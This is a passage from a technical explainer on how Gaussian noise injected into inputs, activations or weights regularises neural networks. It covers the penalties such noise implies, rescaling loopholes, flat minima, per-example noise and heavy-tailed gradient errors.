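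The sinusoid experiment tested the claim about frequency. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and the networks again had six layers of 256 ReLU units. Over ten runs, networks trained with noise or with R learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than networks trained with neither. This confirms that noise and R favour lower frequencies, but not that this is useful, since the high-frequency waves are part of the target.

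A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, networks trained with noise had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than the baselines. Training on R reproduced part of the improvement. Their predictions were also less extreme. Camuto and colleagues point out that a classifier with a small gap isn't necessarily accurate, since random guessing among equally common classes can achieve one.

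They also added noise to test images. Two-layer networks trained with R, or with noise in every layer, lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained with noise on the inputs alone. A lower slope with respect to the input would explain this, and they measured lower slopes in the networks with noise in every layer.

### Where the small-noise formula is weakest

Part of the remainder C is proportional to σₖ², just like R, so it does not become negligible relative to R as the noise shrinks. This part is Bishop's curvature term, the gradient g multiplied by the second derivatives of the network, repeated for every layer. Camuto and colleagues move it into C by a standard approximation. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds noise to brain recordings, the term vanishes if either the network is locally linear in the directions of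 the noise or the loss gradient is close to zero.

ReLU networks only seem to meet the first condition, because the formula misses their curvature, which is concentrated at the bends between linear pieces. Noise pushes some units across the bend at zero, which raises their average output. Noise of standard deviation σ affects only units within roughly σ of the bend, and shifts each by an amount of order σ. If pre-activations are spread smoothly around zero, the total shift is therefore of order σ², the same order as R. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds noise to a hidden representation and uses a smoother activation function because the curvature penalty would be zero almost everywhere with ReLU.

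Shifts of this kind can become part of what a network computes. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) studied recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Networks trained with noise added before the activation function often performed best at test time with noise close to the training level. Without noise, their outputs were consistently off target. The effect appeared in function approximation, maze navigation, position tracking and a set of cognitive tasks, and also in a simple feedforward network. It disappeared when the training noise was very low, and networks with noise added after the activation function did best with none at test time. R cannot explain this preference, because a network trained on the clean loss plus R has learned to work without noise.

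The loss can also make the approximation inaccurate. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier multiplies a hidden activation of 1 by a weight of 10, so its score for the correct answer is 10. Its clean loss is about 0.00005. With noise of variance 1 on the activation, the formula predicts an average loss of about 0.002, but the true value is about 0.87. About one draw in six makes the activation negative, and the large weight turns these draws into confident mistakes. The cross-entropy is nearly flat at a score of 10, so its local curvature doesn't reflect these mistakes. The network is linear, so none of the error comes from the term for the network's curvature. Large noise therefore penalises overconfidence much more than R does, which may be why R reproduced only part of the improvement in calibration.

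### Escaping the penalty by rescaling

A network can also lower the hidden-layer penalty without becoming smoother. Consider

y = w₂(w₁x + ε)

with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and noise variance σ² = 0.1. The slope of the output with respect to the hidden activation is w₂, so for half the squared error the penalty is ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 still gives y = 4x without noise, but the penalty falls to ½ × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.002. The network amplifies the signal before the noise arrives and reduces both afterwards. Larger factors bring the penalty as close to zero as one likes.

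The table compares this with other kinds of regularisation, using the same variance of 0.1, inputs with a mean square of 1, and weight decay of ½ × 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²).

| Regularisation | w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2 | w₁ = 20, w₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise on the hidden activation | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Additive noise on the input | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Multiplicative noise on the hidden activation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
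| Weight decay | 0.04 | 2.0 |

Input noise penalises the squared slope of the whole function, (w₁w₂)², which rescaling cannot change. Rescaling can still shrink the hidden-layer penalty, but the total cannot fall below the input-noise penalty. Camuto and colleagues injected noise into every layer, including the input, so rescaling could not remove the whole penalty in their networks.

Rescaling does not help against multiplicative noise either, and the same scale invariance complicates the Bayesian reading of Gaussian dropout.

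Weight decay penalises this amplification. If the network must keep a slope of 4, the lowest combined penalty from weight decay and hidden noise is 0.13, at w₁ ≈ 3.64 and w₂ ≈ 1.10. This minimum is proportional to the size of the slope, so the combined penalty again favours a flatter function overall. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) makes the general point that internal noise has its intended effect only if signals "cannot be amplified for free" before the noise is added. In that paper, weight decay limits the amplification.

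Normalisation can prevent a network from reducing the effect of noise by enlarging its weights, or make this easier, depending on where it is placed. *Cross-regularization* (2025) adds noise after layer normalisation, which gives each example's activations a standard mean and spread, so larger weights in the layer below don't change the signal-to-noise ratio. A learned scaling factor between the normalisation and the noise would let the network increase that ratio again.

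Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, show what happens when normalisation comes after the noise. They study computer chips with noisy analogue circuits and keep the noise on at test time. In one experiment, they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with additive noise in one layer at a time, and compared free weights with weights confined to the range from −1 to 1. At noise levels that reduced accuracy by about half, the free weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large as the confined ones if the network used batch normalisation, and 0.6 to 1.7 times as large if it did not. Batch normalisation after the noise rescales the amplified signal, so later layers do not have to learn smaller weights to compensate. Layers that sat between a normalisation step and the noise were not protected in this way, and the noise they could tolerate levelled off at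 a fixed value.

The loophole may also explain an apparent conflict between experiments. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) adds noise to networks after training and finds that additive noise does more damage than multiplicative noise of the same intensity. Borras and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained with noise throughout. Their LeNet-5 with batch normalisation lost half its accuracy above chance on CIFAR-10 at a standard deviation of 1.95 for additive noise but 0.63 for multiplicative noise. A network can learn to amplify its signals in response to additive noise only if the noise is present during training. This explanation is only plausible, because the two works used different networks and tasks.

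The growth in scale is sometimes useful. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Without noise, the variance of the code collapses towards zero, which makes it harder to train a second model on the codes. Adding noise to the code forces the variance to grow.

A network can also get around the penalty from multiplicative noise. *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018) points out that a unit cannot improve its own signal-to-noise ratio, but the next layer can improve the ratio by combining units that carry similar signals. Replacing the hidden unit above with ten copies, each with independent noise and a tenth of the outgoing weight, cuts the penalty from 0.8 to 0.08. The number of units limits how much the penalty can be reduced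 this way.

Borras and colleagues found a more extreme way for networks to avoid the effect of noise. Some layers followed by batch normalisation tolerated multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰, with accuracy falling by at most ten percentage points. Their activations had split into values near zero, which stayed near zero when multiplied, and values that the noise made enormous. Later layers only had to distinguish the two groups. Replacing each group with a single value at the noisy layer barely changed accuracy, which supports this explanation.

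### Changing the penalty by changing the noise

Poole and colleagues derived a formula that shows how the form of the noise matters. For a network with one hidden layer, a linear output and squared error, each hidden unit contributes the variance of its noise multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, S. This is exact for noise of any size. With half the squared error and activations h ≥ 0, the common choices give:

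| Noise on the activation | Variance | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | σ² | ½σ²S |
| Poisson-like | σ²h | ½σ²hS |
| Multiplicative | σ²h² | ½σ²h²S |

Additive noise amounts to weight decay on the outgoing weights. The other two types also penalise activity, especially in units with large outgoing weights. Poisson-like noise is still Gaussian, but it is named after the Poisson distribution for random counts, whose variance equals its mean.

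In deeper networks, additive noise can do more than this formula suggests. Poole and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units on MNIST. When trained without noise, it made 154 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 110 with dropout, 92 with Poisson-like noise and 85 with additive Gaussian noise. Additive noise brought little benefit when they used it to learn features in an autoencoder with one hidden layer, where the formula applies more directly.

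Li and Liu (2016), in *Whiteout*, make the variance depend on the weight instead of the activation. Each connection receives its own noise, with variance

σ²|w|^(−γ) + λ

where w is the connection's weight, γ lies between 0 and 2, and λ adds a constant amount. The connection multiplies this noise by w, so in linear regression the penalty for each training example is

½σ²|w|^(2−γ) + ½λw²

summed over the weights. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, this is the lasso, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Keeping λ above zero gives the elastic net, which combines the lasso with weight decay. The lasso tends to set weights to exactly zero, because its pull towards zero stays constant as a weight shrinks, whereas the pull of weight decay fades. In logistic regression the same penalty holds approximately, multiplied by p(1 − p) for each example.

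The regression formula is only a guide for a deep network. In the two-weight network, setting γ = 1 changes the hidden-layer penalty to ½σ²|w₂|. Rescaling by 10 still cuts the penalty, but by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The noise variance also becomes very large for weights near zero, and Li and Liu warn that γ close to 2 can give poor predictions for this reason. They recommend values between about 0.5 and 1.5.

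They report better predictions than dropout when training data are scarce, and results at least as good with larger training sets. Their simulations used 100 training examples, 50 or 70 inputs and five classes, with 50 repetitions. The simulations added noise only to the inputs, so they test the sparse penalty where the theory is most reliable, not its effect on hidden layers.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that the form of the noise can also change how a network organises itself. Their networks had three hidden layers of 32 units with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1. The task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. A modular solution handles each input in a separate group of units, but ordinary training usually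 finds a solution that mixes the inputs and separates them again later.

Qian and colleagues used noise with variance σ²|h|^α, with σ = 0.1. With additive noise (α = 0), the trained networks stayed mixed, as they did without noise. Poisson-like noise (α = 1) and multiplicative noise (α = 2) both produced four distinct groups. They identified the groups by comparing the incoming weights of different units rather than the outputs, which can be equally accurate with or without distinct groups.

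The penalties explain much of this. Weight decay depends only on the total size of the weights, so it can be the same whether a network mixes two signals across two units or keeps them apart, while a penalty on activity can differ. Suppose a linear network copies two inputs through two hidden units, and only one input is active at a time, with value 1. If each input has its own unit, the activations are 1 and 0. If the network mixes them equally, both activations are about 0.71. If the total size of the outgoing weights is the same for each unit, the Poisson-like penalty is proportional to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

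The multiplicative penalty is the same in both cases, since 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. This agrees with a control experiment in which multiplicative noise produced no modules in a linear network. Poisson-like noise did produce modules in a linear network when only one input was active at a time. For more general inputs, modules seem to require a non-linearity. Qian and colleagues found clearer modules with ReLU than with activation functions that level off for large inputs.

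They then removed the noise and added a fixed penalty: the sum, over all weights, of the squared weight times the sending unit's activation raised to the power α. Modules appeared again for both α = 1 and α = 2, so the random fluctuations are not necessary. This worked even though the penalty treats each layer separately and ignores how noise travels to higher layers. Ordinary weight decay produced no modules.

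Stronger multiplicative noise made the networks more modular but less accurate when tested without noise. The number of distinct training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions in the task. With enough examples, networks trained with the new penalty withstood multiplicative noise better than networks trained with weight decay. Qian and colleagues also report much better predictions outside the range of the training data, but for networks that had separate modules built in from the start. All the tasks were small and had a modular solution by design, so it is unknown whether Poisson-like noise would organise a network for images or language in the same way.

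## What does noise on the weights penalise?

Noise on the weights penalises the curvature of the loss. Each training step computes its gradient at w + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise, instead of at the current weights w. On average, training therefore minimises E L(w + ε), the expected loss under this noise. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel et al., 2026) points out that this average is the convolution of the loss with the density of the noise. Whereas input noise blurs the data, weight noise blurs the loss surface, by the same operation that blurs a picture.

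Blurring removes fine detail first. It multiplies a ripple cos(kw) in the loss by exp(−σ²k²/2). With σ = 0.1, a ripple of wavelength 2 keeps 95% of its height, while one of wavelength 0.2 keeps less than 1%. According to *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), Bisla and colleagues (2022) used Gaussian weight noise as a low-pass filter on the loss.

### From blur to curvature

For small noise, a Taylor expansion describes the loss near w:

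L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ εᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ εᵢεⱼHᵢⱼ

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian, both with respect to the weights. Averaging over the noise works as it did for the inputs, and only the diagonal of the Hessian survives:

E L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ½σ² Tr(H)

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) tested this formula on networks they had fine-tuned on a new task, in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. They added Gaussian noise to the fine-tuned weights, averaged the rise in loss over 100 draws, and found that ½σ² Tr(H) matched this average to within 3%.

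For half the squared error, the trace splits into two parts, averaged over the training examples:

Tr(H) = |∇f|² + (f − y) Tr(∇²f)

where ∇f and ∇²f hold the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. These correspond to Bishop's slope and curvature terms, with weights in place of inputs. The curvature term causes less trouble here. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, show that it drops out in two situations. One is a network whose output is linear in each weight when the others stay fixed, as in a linear network, or a ReLU network away from its bends. The diagonal of ∇²f is then zero. The other is a network with enough weights to fit every label exactly. As the noise shrinks, training then selects the perfect fit with the smallest average |∇f|², much as Leen argued for noise on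 the inputs.

### Flat minima

Suppose training can settle in one of two minima. The first has a loss of 0 and a Hessian trace of 100, and the second has a loss of 0.1 and a trace of 1. With σ² = 0.01, the noisy losses are 0.5 and 0.105, so training with noise favours the second, flatter minimum even though its loss without noise is higher.

Researchers have given several reasons why flat minima might generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued that weights in a flat region can be written with few digits, and that a network with a short description length has less capacity to memorise. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason. If the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted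 copy of the training surface, a flat minimum still has a low loss after the shift.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the gap between training and test loss is at most of order √(αr²/n), where n is the number of examples, r is the radius of the region of weights under consideration, and α is the largest Hessian trace in that region, taken over unseen data as well as training data. Under the bound's assumptions, flatness is sufficient for a small gap, but a sharp network could still have a small gap too.

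### Noise balances the layers

The smallest network with two layers is y = w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and independent noise on both weights, the output becomes

(w₁ + ε₁)(w₂ + ε₂) = w₁w₂ + w₁ε₂ + w₂ε₁ + ε₁ε₂

Its mean is still w₁w₂, and its variance is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. For half the squared error, the noise therefore adds exactly

½[σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴]

whatever the label. The σ² part is ½σ² Tr(H), and the σ⁴ part comes from the product of the two noises, which the Taylor expansion left out. With σ² = 0.1, weights of (4, 1) add 0.855 and weights of (2, 2) add 0.405, although both networks compute y = 4x. Noise on the weights pushes the two layers towards equal size.

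A network can avoid the effect of additive noise on a hidden activation by amplifying the signal, but this does not work for noise on the weights. Weights of (20, 0.2) add a penalty of 20.007, because the large first weight multiplies the noise on the second.

Once the layers are balanced, w₁² + w₂² equals 2|m|, where m = w₁w₂ is the slope of the whole network. The penalty is then the lasso penalty σ²|m| plus a constant. For a target slope of 4, the best slope is 3.9, and for any target slope below 0.1 in magnitude, it is exactly zero.

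Orvieto and colleagues derive the same result for linear networks with matrices W₁ and W₂. After balancing, the penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm of the matrix of the network's noise-free outputs on all the training examples. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours low-rank matrices, just as the lasso favours few non-zero weights. They don't recommend using noise to fit such simple models, for which faster algorithms exist.

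### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues argue that the usual measures of flatness cannot explain generalisation. Rescaling two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network by α and 1/α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². In the two-weight network, going from (2, 2) to (20, 0.2) raises the Hessian trace from 8 to about 400 without changing any predictions. Any minimum that generalises well can therefore be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that generalises equally well.

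Other definitions of flatness are no better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured a minimum's flatness by the size of the connected region around it where the loss is nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume for every minimum with non-zero weight matrices, so all of these minima would be equally flat. They also point out that curvature depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary. If training adjusts u = w/10 instead of w, the curvature is 100 times larger, and noise of the same variance raises the expected loss 100 times as much.

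A network's raw Hessian trace therefore cannot be used on its own to predict its test error. This is less of a problem for weight noise as a training method, because training with noise moves the weights from an arbitrary rescaling towards the balanced one, where the penalty depends on the function, as σ²|m| does. The penalty still depends on the coordinates, because someone has to choose how large the noise on each weight should be.

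### Flatness that ignores rescaling

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to make the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size. *ASAM* (2021) introduced a measure of sharpness based on this idea, and Andriushchenko and colleagues show that rescaling does not change it. In the two-weight network, giving each wᵢ noise of variance σ²wᵢ² adds ½(2σ² + σ⁴)m², which depends on the weights only through the slope m.

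| Weights | Extra loss, noise of fixed variance | Extra loss, noise proportional to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.405 | 1.68 |
| (4, 1) | 0.855 | 1.68 |
| (20, 0.2) | 20.007 | 1.68 |

*Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) uses a coarser version for training. Each weight in a filter, the group of weights that produces one feature, receives Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to the norm of the whole filter.

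Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, keep the ordinary trace but take its minimum over all rescalings. Although rescaling can make any good solution sharp, some bad solutions stay sharp however they are rescaled. For a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, they find that this minimum is about √d Σⱼ|aⱼ|, again a lasso penalty, where aⱼ is the outgoing weight of unit j once the unit is rescaled so that its incoming weight vector has length 1.

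Vardhan and colleagues then study labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. If a ReLU network fits the training data perfectly but its hidden units point almost entirely in the wrong directions, its trace is at least about √n times the lowest possible for a perfect fit, even after the best rescaling. They also prove that the flattest perfect fits generalise if a two-layer network can represent the labels almost exactly and the label noise shrinks as the dataset grows. In their experiments on labels that depend on a single direction, the flattest solution generalised with every activation function they tried except the ReLU. They cite two earlier papers that construct flattest solutions with poor test performance, and attribute that performance to special discrete data.

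Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, connects flatness in the weights to smoothness in the inputs. The first layer multiplies x by W₁, so the output depends on both only through z = W₁x. Let u be the gradient of the output with respect to z. The gradient with respect to W₁ has size |u||x|, and the gradient with respect to x has size at most ‖W₁‖|u|, where ‖W₁‖ is the most that W₁ can stretch a vector of length 1. Therefore

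|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x|) · |∇_W₁ f|

If a network's output barely responds to changes in its first-layer weights, it also barely responds to changes in its inputs, unless those weights are large. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights' size and the gradient with respect to them, because a tenfold increase in W₁ cuts that gradient tenfold. Weight noise therefore indirectly penalises the same slope that input noise does.

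Miyagawa then treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and defines the Hessian trace on the resulting space. The trace depends on how one measures distances in that space. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes earlier work showing that flatness is invariant for any neural network once the distance measure is explicit. The choice of measure still needs a justification. To bound the test error, Miyagawa also assumes that the training points cover the data distribution closely, which is demanding for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

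Sharpness is still not a good predictor of test error after its dependence on scale is removed. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured scale-invariant sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found that its rank correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. They also studied fine-tuned image and language models. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. They computed both the worst loss near the weights and the Gaussian average, but mainly used the worst loss. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly.

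To find out whether adding noise would improve a network, one has to train that same network with and without noise, because comparing different trained networks does not settle the question.

### Small gains from plain weight noise

Zhang and colleagues did this with a pretrained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, which they fine-tuned on three datasets with five runs each. In the table, "two-sided noise" means averaging the gradients at w + ε and w − ε.

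| Test accuracy | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.8 ± 0.7% | 76.0 ± 0.4% | 61.7 ± 0.8% |
| Gaussian weight noise | 60.4 ± 0.1% | 76.3 ± 0.0% | 62.3 ± 0.5% |
| Two-sided noise | 62.3 ± 0.3% | 77.4 ± 0.3% | 66.6 ± 0.1% |

Ordinary weight noise improved results by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, about the size of the run-to-run variation. Laplace and uniform noise did about as well as Gaussian noise, as expected if only the variance matters.

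Two-sided noise has the same average loss as ordinary noise, so the trace formula alone cannot explain its advantage. The gradient at w + ε is roughly g + Hε plus a smaller term that produces the curvature penalty. Hε averages to zero, but it is proportional to σ, while the penalty term is proportional to σ², so for small noise the random term is much larger. At w − ε the random term has the opposite sign, so averaging the two gradients cancels it. This takes at least twice the computation per step, and the comparison with ordinary noise does not adjust for the difference.

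Random noise also has to be large to have much effect. The main alternative is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) found that random noise has to move the weights orders of magnitude further than SAM does. The reason is that, by the trace formula, a random step of length r from a minimum in N dimensions raises the loss by about ½r² Tr(H)/N, while the worst step of that length raises it by ½r²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. If N is a million and the trace is 10λ, the random step has to be about 300 times longer to raise the loss by the same amount.

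### Wide networks and layer-wise noise

Large noise runs into a different problem in wide networks. Take a linear network with d hidden units, one output with outgoing weights a, and an input of length 1. According to the formula of Orvieto and colleagues, noise on all the weights adds

½σ²(|a|² + |W₁x|²) + ½σ⁴d

With the usual scaling of initial weights, only the second part grows with the width. For σ² = 0.1, it rises from 0.005 with one hidden unit to 5 with a thousand.

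In this linear network, the σ⁴ part does not depend on the weights, so it does not move the minimum. It reflects random scatter in the output, which makes each gradient less reliable. Orvieto and colleagues trained such networks on synthetic data. Training with noise on all the weights at once minimised the penalised loss with 50 hidden units, but did not come close with 300. In deeper networks, the products of noises also multiply the remaining weights, so they can shift the minimum.

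They solve this by adding noise to only one randomly chosen layer at each step, and multiplying the noise variance by the number of layers to make up for the steps in which that layer gets no noise. Noise from different layers is then never multiplied together. In the two-weight network, half the steps add 2σ²w₁²/2 on average and the other half add 2σ²w₂²/2. The overall average is ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which has no σ⁴ term but keeps the balancing effect.

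Orvieto and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained on 1,024 images of clothing. Layer-wise noise raised the test accuracy, whereas noise on all layers at once did not. They also trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Layer-wise noise raised accuracy by 0.3 points from a baseline of about 94.4%, averaged over three runs. Noise on all layers helped only when very small, and hurt accuracy for σ above 0.1. The theory predicts this pattern, though a gain of 0.3 points over a well-tuned baseline is modest.

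### Drawing noise for each example

Another way to reduce the fluctuations is to give each example in a mini-batch its own noise. Local reparameterisation makes this cheap, and its simplest form follows from one fact about Gaussians. Let x be a row of inputs to a layer, and let Z be a matrix of independent draws from N(0, σ²), one per weight. Entry j of xZ is

Σᵢ xᵢZᵢⱼ

This is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ² Σᵢ xᵢ² = σ²|x|². Different entries use different columns of Z, so they are independent. Therefore

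xZ ~ N(0, σ²|x|²I)

The layer's noisy pre-activations x(W + Z) have the same distribution as xW plus independent noise of variance σ²|x|². For x = (3, 4) and σ² = 0.01, each pre-activation receives noise of variance 0.25. Noise on the biases adds another σ² to the variance. The program must also differentiate the factor |x|, because changes in earlier layers alter the size of the noise.

Separate draws matter because of how errors average out. If V is the variance of the loss on one example and C is the covariance between two examples, Kingma and colleagues show that the variance of the average loss over a batch of M examples is

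V/M + C(M − 1)/M

C is positive on average when the examples share the noise. With V = 1, C = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the variance is about 0.101. Drawing the noise separately for each example makes C zero and reduces the variance to 0.001, about a hundredth as much.

Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient in a network with three hidden layers on MNIST. They used batches of 1,000 and noise proportional to each weight, with noise variances that training could adjust. For the top layer, they found:

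| Noise | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix for the whole batch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| A separate weight matrix for each example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The reduction is far less than a hundredfold because even separate draws leave the variation within each example. Local reparameterisation also does better than separate matrices, although both give every example its own noise. Many different matrices Z produce the same pre-activations, and drawing the pre-activations directly avoids that irrelevant variation. Local reparameterisation is much faster as well, taking 7.4 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) compared with 1,635.

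### Does per-example noise reduce errors?

Leblanc and colleagues derive the same identity for xZ and test whether the noise improves accuracy. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and three linear layers of width 120 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They tried seven noise levels with five random seeds each. Without noise, the network misclassified 69.85% of test images. At their best levels, shared noise reduced this to 65.08% (σ = 0.04) and per-example noise to 62.41% (σ = 0.02). Per-example noise did better than shared noise at six of the seven levels and tied with it at the smallest.

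At the same σ, shared and per-example noise on the same layers have the same average loss, so a gap between them would have to come from the fluctuations. But the identity covers only linear layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so noise on those weights produces correlated disturbances, which are not equivalent to independent noise at each position. Leblanc and colleagues leave this case to future work and do not say whether they also applied shared noise to the convolutional layers, so part of the gap could come from a difference in which layers received noise.

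They also compared different forms of Gaussian noise, in which the standard deviation could vary between weights. For the text tasks, they used fully connected networks on weighted word counts to classify news articles by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (IMDB).

| Test error | CIFAR-100 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 69.85% | 8.43% | 11.10% |
| Same noise on every weight | 62.41% | 8.37% | 11.04% |
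| Noise follows the recent variance of the gradient | 62.56% | 8.32% | 10.99% |
| More noise where squared gradients are large | 62.13% | 8.37% | 11.22% |
| More noise where squared gradients are small | 64.56% | 8.51% | 11.03% |

The best gain on text was 0.11 points, and two of the combinations were worse than no noise. Leblanc and colleagues suggest that word counts already produce a smooth loss surface, which leaves little for noise to improve.

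Averaging several noise draws per step did not help either. On CIFAR-100, the error was 61.85% with one draw and 62.61% with 128, perhaps because a batch with per-example noise already averages over many draws. The same kind of noise gave 62.41% in the comparison of shapes, 0.56 points above the one-draw result here, which gives an idea of the uncertainty. Leblanc and colleagues report no error bars, so the ranking of the three best shapes on CIFAR-100 means little.

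A network that gets 70% of test images wrong has far more room for improvement than a strong one. The gain on CIFAR-100 was more than seven points, compared with 0.3 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 to 0.6 points for ordinary noise on the fine-tuned ResNet-34. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of network size, but they give no reason to expect a seven-point gain in a larger, well-tuned network. The variance argument for per-example draws applies to networks of any size, but Leblanc and colleagues' experiments do not show whether lower variance also means fewer errors in large convolutional networks or transformers.

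## Does the randomness itself help, or only the average penalty?

The penalties derived so far all come from averaging over the noise. A training step usually uses a single draw of the noise, so its gradient is the gradient of the averaged loss plus a random error with mean zero. The change in the averaged loss is the explicit effect of the noise, and the effect of the random errors on training is the implicit effect. To separate the two, one can compare a network trained with noise to the same network trained with the random errors reduced or removed.

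There are two ways to reduce the randomness while keeping the average penalty. Averaging the gradient over M independent noise draws at each step leaves the averaged loss unchanged and divides the variance of the gradient error from the noise by M, so 16 draws reduce its standard deviation to a quarter. Training on the clean loss plus a formula such as R, the penalty for activation noise, removes the injected noise. But R only approximates the average penalty, so a difference in results could also come from the approximation.

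The error need not be Gaussian even when the noise is. Suppose a network with one weight outputs w(x + ε) and the loss is half the squared error. The random part of its gradient is

(2wx − y)ε + w(ε² − σ²)

The noise enters the gradient twice, through the output and through the activation that multiplies the output error. This produces the ε² term, which is skewed. For positive w, it cannot fall below −wσ² but has no upper limit, and large values are much more common than under a Gaussian.

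### Heavier tails in the gradient than in the noise

Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, prove a version of this for deep networks. For the gradient error X of a single weight on a single example, they bound the probability of a large value by

P(|X| > x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/C)^(1/r))

where C is a constant and a larger r allows heavier tails. A Gaussian has r = ½. Additive noise on the activations gives r = 1, an exponential tail. Multiplicative noise gives r = (L + i)/2 for the weights of layer i in a network of L layers, because each layer multiplies in another random factor. In a four-layer network, r therefore rises from 2.5 in the first layer to 4 in the last. At x = 16C, the bound is about 0.0000002 for r = 1 and 0.27 for r = 4.

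These are upper limits, so the true tails could be lighter. However, Camuto and colleagues show that the limits are tight for networks with one unit per layer and one-dimensional data. They also measured the gradient errors of a four-layer network at initialisation, averaged over the whole dataset, and found them skewed and heavy-tailed for both kinds of noise.

They attribute the skew to the activation function because the skew disappeared when they made the network linear. The one-weight network above is linear and still has skewed errors, but the direction of the skew depends on the sign of w. Their measurement combined many weights, so opposite skews may have cancelled.

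### Averaging the noise lowers the training loss

Camuto and colleagues trained four-layer networks to fit a sum of sine waves, using the whole dataset at every step so that the injected noise was the only source of randomness. Averaging over 16 noise draws gave a lower training loss than using one, with both additive and multiplicative noise. The training loss fell gradually as the number of draws increased, and the same happened on MNIST with multiplicative noise.

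One experiment tested whether the shape of the error distribution matters by adding artificial errors to the gradients of the 16-draw networks. Errors from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution reproduced the training path of the one-draw networks. Gaussian errors did not, and the training loss was lower than with one draw.

In one comparison on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with ordinary mini-batches, convolutional networks trained on R consistently had a lower test loss than those trained with additive noise of variance 0.1. Camuto and colleagues (2020) found nearly identical test losses on SVHN at the same variance, so the advantage probably depends on the network and training settings.

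Another experiment varied the strength of multiplicative noise on SVHN. As the variance rose, the gradient errors became more skewed and heavier-tailed, and networks trained with more draws per step began to do better on test data. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with R, because averaging over draws does not change the expected training loss.

### How skewed errors could move training off the minimum

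Suppose the loss is ½w² and the learning rate is 1. Each step then moves w to the minimum at 0 and adds an error. Let the error be −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The error has mean zero, so the average value of w is at the minimum, but w equals −1 after about nine steps out of ten.

Camuto and colleagues model this effect with α-stable distributions, in which α controls how heavy the tails are and a second parameter controls the skew. The Gaussian is the case α = 2. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the weights occasionally make long jumps during training. These jumps help the weights escape narrow valleys in the loss, which could be useful, but they can also shift where the weights spend most of their time.

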